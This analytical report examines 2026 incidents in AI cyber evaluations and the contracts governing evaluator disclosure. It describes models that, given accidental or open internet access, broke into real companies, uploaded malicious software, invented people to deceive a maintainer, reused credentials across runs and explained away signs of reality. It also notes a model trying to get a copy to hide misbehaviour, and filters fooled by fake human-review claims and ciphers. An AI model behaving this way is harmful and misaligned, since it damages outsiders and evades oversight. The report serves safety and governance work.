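Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic's prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but access was available because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

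In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site where programmers download code. The software stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. All these models had their safety training and lacked only the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public.

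Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but even a low rate matters when testing takes thousands of runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says that testing a model before release usually takes at least thousands of them. At a rate of one in 10,000, a series of 5,000 runs has a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident.

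Spot checks are also likely to miss events this rare. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It hasn't published the sample size. If Anthropic reviewed 1 per cent of transcripts, the chance of missing all six runs was about 94 per cent.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its full review had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from across the company and found nothing else as serious.

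Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional target. Meta confirmed a case that week, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Google was last, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin argues that the public had taken one supplier's mistake for four companies losing control of four models. This is right about how the models got online, but it doesn't address what they did there.

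### The test that allowed internet access

AISI's case began on 25 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing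 it depended on somebody being alert.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

According to AISI, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear impossible within the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the open internet. AISI also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

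The internet also connected runs that AISI had meant to keep apart. Each model had its own isolated machine, but one model left public messages offering to work with others on the same task. Later models found and reused accounts it had set up. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's model had left in public. An evaluator that tests several developers' models at once therefore can't treat the runs as independent if they can all reach the same public websites.

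AISI's rate of about one run in 12 and Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 measure different things. The models AISI tested all had working internet access and a very difficult task. In many of the runs Anthropic reviewed, the model may have had no way to leave the test environment.

### Can instructions keep a model in?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. It has since retreated from this, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

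In later experiments, Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from other computers during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could recognise the real internet, but it tended to explain the signs away once it had committed to a plan.

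Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder that the model must not touch any system outside the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 steps, so a sentence at the top of the prompt looks like weak protection. The experiment may understate the value of such a sentence, though, because the model was already misbehaving when it read the reminder, and a clear rule at the start might have prevented the first bad step. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

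Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Instructions take little effort and are worth writing well, but the network has to contain the model even when it ignores them.

### Who was responsible?

| Task | Anthropic's runs at Irregular | AISI's test |
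|---|---|---|
| Setting up the network | Irregular, which left it open by mistake | AISI, which opened it on purpose |
| Checking it before the runs | Neither company caught the error | AISI knew it was open but had not reassessed the risk |
| Watching the runs | Nobody in real time | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Finding the problem | Anthropic, from 23 July | AISI, on 28 July |
| Telling those affected | Anthropic, on 27 July | AISI, partly with GitHub |

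The word "misunderstanding" could mean two things here. Irregular may have thought Anthropic wanted internet access, in which case the two companies needed a written agreement. Or both may have wanted a closed network and neither checked that they had one. Anthropic says that neither side knew about the open connection, which suggests the second explanation. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave an account that also suggests this. He told Bloomberg in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, since the earliest known incident was in January.

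Either way, trying to open an outside website from the test machine before the model started would have exposed the problem.

Irregular built the environment, so it was responsible for the setting. But the developer shares the responsibility for checking it, because the developer decides whether to supply a model without its filters and can refuse until it has seen proof that the network is closed. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a good attitude for an engineering team, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a victim. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether police had been in touch, but none of them answered.

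#### Telling the victims and the other developers

Anthropic identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Without being told, they might never have known to change their passwords. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and they worked together to remove what the models had left behind and warn the users involved. OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that the affected parties in the Irregular case had been notified, but didn't say who notified them. When several developers' models attack the same website, each developer can easily assume that another has notified the site's owner.

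The testers and developers took different amounts of time to tell each other about problems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. AISI found its problem on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before it published. With earlier notice, OpenAI could have used those six days to ask its other testers to look for the same behaviour.

### How much did Irregular explain?

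Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the model helps a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Its engineers normally check that the company names they choose don't match a real business, but this time they missed an obscure website. In a handful of runs, models that should have attacked an internal address attacked the real site instead. Irregular adds that these attacks were hard to spot because they usually happened hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of attacks the model was supposed to make.

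Irregular's explanation of the matching name is reasonable, but it doesn't fit everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic's three July incidents took place in different scenarios, and a matching name caused only one. Irregular also doesn't say how many runs went wrong, how long the network had been open, or whose job it was to check. Its spokesperson told Martin that no sophisticated hacking was involved, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of how far Mythos 5 went.

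Critics called Irregular's report "marketing spin" (Centers, 2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*). The phrase is harsh, but they were right that Irregular disclosed little beyond what its customers had already announced. In early August, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether any other clients had been affected, and Google turned out to be one. Irregular has a partial defence. It said it had timed its report to respect its customers' own disclosures, and an evaluator that names a client without permission may break its contract and lose the client. But this left Irregular the least free to describe the shared fault, even though it knew the most about it.

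The developers seem unlikely to have staged the incidents to show off their models, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. Companies rarely promote a product by admitting that it broke into other people's databases, and AISI has no product to promote.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had resumed them and had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks to commit to a set of practices:

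- The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the evaluator keeps the API keys outside the environment and verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the evaluator asks the model to look for ways out, under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt sets out permitted targets and actions. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
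- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These practices deal with most of what went wrong at Irregular. Anthropic also adopted them for its own tests, which makes it easier to ask others to follow them. But the published version has no deadline for reporting an incident, no rule about who tells the victims, and no outside check that evaluators comply.

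AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests too. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most evaluations after tightening its internet controls, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work. In August, OpenAI promised to review its own terms for outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

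The most general standard so far is *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance published on 12 November. It covers tests in which a model can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or has reduced safeguards. It tells organisations to use short-lived credentials, to work out in advance how a model could misuse its access, and to test that their emergency shutdown works. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is working on best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but that it isn't seeking to impose requirements. Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking tests safely, but doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

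The problem continued in October, when models in tests involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the models accessed no private data. The test was an alignment evaluation, meant to examine how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Anthropic's practices apply to cyber-related evaluations, so rules with the same scope could miss a case like this. It would be safer to apply the rules to any test in which a model can run code and reach a network.

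Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers moved quickly after the summer to contain models, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. One of Anthropic's results supports this. A new monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. However, Anthropic's live monitors did catch the incident when tested on the transcript.

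### Terms for Calder and Fenwick

Suppose Calder and Fenwick are drafting a contract for their hacking test with these incidents in mind. They could agree the following:

1. Fenwick keeps the test machines off the internet, apart from the connection to Calder's API, and stores copies of any tools the model needs on a local server.
2. Before each run, a program on the test machine tries to reach several outside addresses. Calder supplies the model without its filters only after seeing every attempt fail.
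3. If a test does need the internet, a named person at each organisation approves a list of sites and what the model may do on them. The approval lapses when the model changes.
4. Fenwick registers every web address that appears in the scenario, confirms that the task has a solution, and gives the model a way to give up.
5. The prompt names the permitted targets and forbids all others.
6. A monitor cuts the connection if traffic goes anywhere else. Either side can stop a run, but both must agree to restart it.
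7. Each side tells the other about a suspected incident within 24 hours. Fenwick also warns any other developer whose models used the same environment.
8. Fenwick tells affected outsiders within 72 hours of identifying them, and Calder does so if Fenwick fails to. No confidentiality clause applies to these warnings. The contract also settles who pays for the damage.
9. Fenwick keeps transcripts and network logs for a year.

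Registering the fictional company's web address costs a few pounds a year and guarantees that no stranger owns it. This wouldn't have helped in every case. Irregular reports that one model went to a different site with a similar name.

The table applies the preventive terms to the known incidents. The entries are judgements, based on what each company has published.

| Incident | Closed network, checked (1–2) | Addresses and task checked (4) | Clear scope (5) | Live monitor (6) |
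|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a matching name | Prevents | Probably prevents | Helps | Stops early |
| Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Prevents | Little effect | Helps a little | Stops early |
| Research model breaks into an application | Prevents | Helps, since it couldn't reach its intended target | Helps | Stops early |
| Opus 4.6 breaks in after failing to abandon its task | Prevents | Probably helps, by letting it give up | Unclear | Probably stops early |
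| OpenAI's model attacks a matching website | Prevents | Probably prevents | Unclear | Probably stops early |
| Meta's and Google's cases at Irregular | Prevents | Unclear | Unclear | Probably stops early |
| AISI's test | Prevents, but changes the test | Helps | Helps a little | Stops early |

A closed network is enough for most tests. The AISI case is harder because open internet access was part of the experiment. Irregular also defends its use of open access, arguing that real attackers use the internet and that a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. Local copies of common tools would meet AISI's stated purpose at much lower risk. For the remaining tests, a list of approved sites isn't enough by itself, because a site such as GitHub is useful for downloads but is also where Mythos 5 behaved worst. Under the third term, Calder and Fenwick could let the model read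 the site but not create accounts or post.

The reporting terms would also have made a difference. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, which would have broken the 24-hour limit. Anthropic called the victims about three days after it had identified the incidents, roughly at the 72-hour limit. Irregular would have been free to warn outsiders without waiting for its customers.

Some of these terms will be unpopular. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to report on a model, and the runs that went wrong lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. Having the model do a long search for a way out could use up half the available time. Fenwick could do the long check earlier, with one of Calder's older models, and repeat only a short version with the new one. This would save time but be less safe, because the new model might find a gap that the older one missed.

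Live monitoring also raises the same dispute as logs. If Calder monitored the model's reasoning, it would see all of Fenwick's questions. A monitor that checks only where network traffic goes reveals much less, and a model can't persuade it. Fenwick could run that monitor itself and give Calder the alerts.

Calder's last term, that Fenwick delete its transcripts when the engagement ends, is probably the hardest to accept. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed. Calder couldn't carry out a similar review because it agreed to log only the time and volume of Fenwick's queries. If Fenwick's model had broken into a stranger's server and Fenwick had then deleted the transcripts on schedule, nobody could have told the server's owner.

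## Who decides what is published

The contracts that made Irregular wait for its customers before explaining its mistake also govern what evaluators can tell the public about a model. Most give the developer a right of pre-publication review, which lets it read an evaluator's report first and sometimes change or block it. OpenAI describes its version as a "confidentiality and accuracy review", but the contract excerpts it published with that description require the evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts don't limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for an answer.

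### Four reasons for withholding a finding

A developer may want to withhold a finding because it would help attackers, reveals a trade secret, is wrong, or is embarrassing. METR's work includes an example of each.

In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, one for public safety and four to protect intellectual property. METR read the full text and assessed the cuts in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It noted that one of the four intellectual property cuts contained only commercially sensitive information. METR thought all five cuts were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR also reworded one of its own minor criticisms because the original wording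 revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training since the previous model.

A developer can warn a tester about errors before results are published. In November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. OpenAI had described that version as final only a day earlier. METR reran the tests. Without the warning, it might have published misleading figures, and it had no obvious way to discover the bug itself.

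Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them thought so. METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and said so publicly. The finding was embarrassing, but disclosing it only corrected Anthropic's account and gave nothing to attackers or competitors.

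A clause like OpenAI's would cover all four cases. Its definition of confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and any non-public information the evaluator obtains about the company's products or research. That covers both a miscounted survey answer and a training method, so the developer never has to say which reason it is relying on.

Narrower clauses could give each reason its own rule. Calder and Fenwick, the invented developer and evaluator from earlier sections, might agree to these:

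| Reason | What Calder may require | Who has the final say | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps attackers | Removal of working details | Calder, until the deadline | When Calder fixes the flaw, or after a fixed period; never for weapons recipes |
| It reveals a trade secret | Removal of items on an agreed list | An outside referee, if they disagree | When the information becomes public |
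| It is wrong | A chance to correct it, or a printed reply | Fenwick | At publication |
| It is embarrassing | Nothing | Fenwick | No restriction |

Facts that are both commercially sensitive and awkward for the developer are hard cases, but a general statement can often tell readers what they need to know without the secret detail. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that its models write before answering, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible, then investigated further and found that it might not have been. The details of the training were commercially sensitive, and the correction was awkward. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but its review did say that there had been some pressure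 of this kind. Anthropic revised its own report and later published more about the problem.

Evaluators can also tell readers how much a missing passage matters. METR judges redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. The last test is especially useful to readers who can't see the passage. In the 2025 review, METR found that only the redactions about differences between models mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public summary of what it had shared about those differences.

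### How findings reach the public

The quickest route to publication is a summary in the developer's system card, which usually appears at launch. The developer controls the text and can choose which results to emphasise, but that doesn't always make the summary worse. Lucas Sato of METR acknowledged that OpenAI's system card was clearer than METR's own report about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also disclosed the unflattering fact that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment.

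A separate report lets the evaluator explain its methods and doubts in its own words. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after it reviewed them. The review can be quick. METR sent OpenAI a draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November 2025 and published the report five days later.

Some published reports leave out material. Sato listed what METR had cut from the public version of its GPT-5 report: details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist of safety-related assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before launch. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He gave this list in a comment on the internet forum LessWrong, but it would have been better in the report itself, since many of the report's readers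 would never see the comment.

Other findings stay private. In METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, each company received its own confidential report, and the public got a joint report of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. A private report can describe a weakness in enough detail for engineers to fix it, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

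In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first and agreeing to stay quiet for a fixed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. After that, the researcher can publish even if the maker has done nothing. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, which an open-ended approval clause doesn't.

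A 90-day deadline works less well for AI models than for software. A software maker can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but an AI developer may be able to block one wording of a jailbreak while similar ones still work. Some findings aren't faults that can be repaired. If a model is very good at planning cyberattacks, 90 days won't change that, although the developer could use the time to add monitoring or restrict who gets the model. A sensible rule would let the evaluator publish at the deadline that a problem exists and how serious it is, while withholding any instructions that would still be dangerous.

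In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, said the field still needed protocols for sharing findings without exposing commercially sensitive information, but it didn't propose any.

### What evaluators reveal about their own terms

METR has published unusually detailed accounts of its terms, which have changed considerably since its first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did that early work under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. This was one reason it asked people not to call the work an audit.

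The table compares later terms, as METR and its staff have described them.

| METR report | Developer's power over it | Changes METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed it | Cuts listed by Sato |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it | None to conclusions or tone |
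| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | One minor criticism reworded |
| Anthropic's report on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it | None to conclusions or tone |

METR's GPT-5 report and its later OpenAI reports include a "note on independence". In the note for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and would not be used to approve conclusions about safety. Under the contract, however, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

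An informal understanding offers some protection, because a company that broke it would damage a relationship it presumably values. But it depends on the people involved, and a new head of communications might see no reason to honour a promise that isn't in the contract. If both sides already agree on the purpose of the review, the developer should lose little by writing that purpose into the contract.

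Anthropic's terms in 2026 gave it broader control, since it could veto METR's reviews altogether. They were also more open, because METR could say publicly that a review was under way and indicate whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This makes a veto harder to hide, because people will ask questions if an announced review hasn't appeared months later. They still couldn't tell whether Anthropic had vetoed the review or METR was slow to finish it, so a publication deadline would make the arrangement stronger. METR says it wants future reviews to be subject only to redactions, with no general veto.

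Apollo Research's work is harder to compare on this point because OpenAI reviewed its o1 report but did not say, in describing the review, what, if anything, changed. Apollo and METR have also needed permission to discuss their findings with each other. During the 2025 review, Anthropic had to allow METR to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Two evaluators who each find part of the same problem may never realize it if they can't tell each other which model they are testing.

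#### Has review changed the verdict?

The May 2026 review is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but didn't, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company asked for no redactions. OpenAI likewise approved a report that described GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating and its attempt to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

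In all these cases, though, METR agreed with the developer that the overall risk was low, so none of them really tested the veto. Published reports can't show how developers would treat a report concluding that a company was about to release something dangerous, because a vetoed report would not be among them.

Review can also change a report without any censorship. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's argument, but the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the criticisms by improving its own report or supplying more information. Review should work this way, but someone who reads only the final documents will see a stronger argument and fewer criticisms than the earlier drafts contained.

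METR has become more open about changes to its reviews. In 2025 it gave the old totals in a footnote. In March 2026 it printed the criticisms it had removed, and in May it published its original and updated reviews together and told readers to start with the original. This causes the developer some embarrassment but gives the public a fair picture of how much the outside review achieved.

Delays in publication have mattered more than deletions. METR's May review appeared three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. METR had the material for about seven weeks before submitting its final versions, and publication followed 11 days later, so the approval step caused only a small part of the delay. The review could still influence how Anthropic assesses its next model, but it came too late for anyone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6. METR also relied partly on the time that had passed, agreeing that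 the risk was low partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a risky field of research.

#### Silence that no contract requires

Evaluators also limit what their own staff say. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company has a model close to some level of ability. It treats even confirming that it lacks access to a model as a possible leak, because people could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds several rivals' secrets, but they mean that some of the best-informed people in the field can say little about it outside their official reports.

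Taking money from developers can also threaten an evaluator's independence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and model usage from developers, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download, so METR could presumably publish those reports without asking anyone. An evaluator that wants the same freedom with a closed model usually has to wait for the public release and give up deeper access.

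### Protection for researchers without a contract

Someone who tests a public model as an ordinary customer has not signed a non-disclosure agreement, but may break the company's terms of service. Those terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and much safety research involves such attempts. The company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre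 that would pass each report to every company affected.

In 2026, developers learned at different times about the faulty tests at Irregular and AISI. A shared centre with a list of contacts and a duty to forward reports could have shortened the delays.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals, including Anthropic's policy on reporting shared flaws and the bounties for jailbreaks. But Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith under its bounty for security flaws, so the protection is weakest for researchers who have embarrassed the company.

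The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that attackers can claim to be researchers. A developer that sees an account trying hundreds of ways to extract a nerve agent recipe can't tell from the queries whether the user is a criminal or a chemist testing the safeguards, and it may need to suspend the account at once. Longpre and colleagues proposed letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, and giving suspended users a proper appeal. This would help established academics more than pseudonymous jailbreakers, who would have to identify themselves to somebody. A promise not to sue is easier to grant than a promise not to suspend accounts, since a company can stop a dangerous account immediately and decide later whether to sue the person behind it.

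A safe harbour does little for an evaluator like Fenwick while it is working under contract. Fenwick's main legal risk comes from the non-disclosure agreement it signed, and a public promise to people without a contract doesn't override that agreement. Fenwick needs equivalent protection in the agreement itself.

### A serious flaw two days before launch

Suppose that on Tuesday, Fenwick finds that Calder's new model will write working attack code if the request is split into several innocent-looking steps. The method works in 18 of 20 attempts with all safeguards on. Calder plans to release the model on Thursday. Its safety team reproduces the result but considers it minor, because the code works only against outdated software and Calder monitors accounts for misuse. Fenwick replies that many hospitals still run that software. Fenwick and Calder agree on the facts, so a review for accuracy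 can't settle their dispute over how serious the result is.

The table shows whom Fenwick may tell under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement with no right to publish | Calder | Calder |
| Summary in Calder's system card | Calder | Calder, which decides what readers learn |
| Report that needs written approval | Calder | Anyone, if Calder approves |
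| The same, but results from released models are exempt | Calder | Anyone, once Fenwick repeats the result on the public model |
| Review limited to redactions | Calder | Anyone, without the attack details, once the review ends |
| Disclosure after 90 days | Calder | Anyone, after a fix or 90 days |
| Right to escalate | Calder, its board and a government tester | Depends on the other terms |

In the first six arrangements, Fenwick can tell only Calder before the launch. A faster review wouldn't solve this, because even the five days between METR's draft and its publication in November 2025 would run past Thursday. OpenAI's published excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but that exception doesn't cover a voluntary warning.

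The exemption for released models becomes useful on Thursday afternoon, because Fenwick could open an ordinary account, repeat its 20 attempts and report the result. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts contains such an exemption, and METR says it can freely publish the parts of its OpenAI evaluations that rest only on public information. But Fenwick would be acting as a customer, so Calder's terms of service might forbid the attempts, and a safe harbour would matter after all. The exemption wouldn't help if Fenwick had found the flaw in an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards. OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes unreleased versions and snapshots, so results from those can stay confidential even after the finished model is on sale.

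Fenwick is free to publish, but it shouldn't necessarily publish everything. If it posted the method on launch day, attackers could use it before Calder blocked it. Fenwick could instead announce that it had found a serious weakness, give the success rate, and withhold the method for 90 days. Hospitals would still know to update their software.

None of this gives Calder's leaders a second opinion before they decide whether to launch. The contract needs to give Fenwick a right to warn, separate from the right to publish. This could let Fenwick send a short memo to a named board member and to a government tester such as AISI whenever it rates a flaw above an agreed severity. Calder would receive the same memo and could attach its reply. The government tester couldn't stop the launch under a voluntary arrangement, but it might know whether hospitals were exposed, which neither Calder nor Fenwick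 can easily find out in two days.

Calder could object that a nervous evaluator would escalate every disagreement, and that each memo gives more people access to sensitive information. An agreed severity threshold limits the number of escalations. The memo reveals little sensitive information if it describes the effect of the flaw and leaves out the prompts.

Fenwick could also ask for the right to add one sentence to Calder's system card if the card mentions Fenwick's tests. Fenwick could use the sentence to say that it disagrees with Calder's judgement of a finding. The sentence would appear on launch day and pose almost no security risk, since it would reveal neither the method nor any trade secret.

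## Government testers, clearances and classified work

A government tester could do more with Fenwick's warning than Fenwick could, because it can ask intelligence officials whether anyone is already attacking hospitals in this way. This access to secret information is the best reason for a developer to work with a government tester. But a government tester also brings risks that a nonprofit doesn't. The government may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and politicians can change what the testers do.

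### What a state can bring

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secret information. Investigators examine the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and they can consult police and intelligence files that Calder can't, so the check is much deeper than any Calder could run on a freelancer. It still fails sometimes, as when Edward Snowden, who had a top-secret clearance, took documents from America's National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted military secrets in an online chat group about a decade later, also had one. Requiring clearances shrinks the pool of testers, because they take time and often exclude foreigners.

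Cleared testers can use classified knowledge of threats. UK AISI notes that working out how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. Fenwick can test whether a model explains a known attack, but it can't tell whether the explanation gives a particular hostile group a step it lacks.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. American law can treat information about designing them as secret even when someone outside the government works it out, so a private firm that wrote good test questions might have no right to keep them. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, whose specialists began testing Claude in a classified environment in 2024. The agency used its secret knowledge to write a list of signs that Anthropic's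 staff were allowed to read, for telling worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic built a filter from the list and announced in August 2025 that the filter had sorted conversations with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. Outsiders can't check whether the list covers the right dangers.

Governments also have secure facilities, but using them can undo a protection described earlier by adding a copy of the weights that someone could steal. If the test questions are secret, a tester can't send them over the internet to Calder's ordinary servers. Calder would have to put a copy of the weights in a government facility, or with a cloud company that runs a separate service for classified work. A classified test therefore needs a stronger justification than an ordinary one, and Calder should ask which questions have to be secret.

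### What the institutes found in 2025

Much government testing needs no secret facility. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and web browser for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system worked, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

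AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with the safeguards off, and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters.

Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and showed them the filters' scores. Testers fooled the filters with messages falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and with ciphers and substituted characters. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that method.

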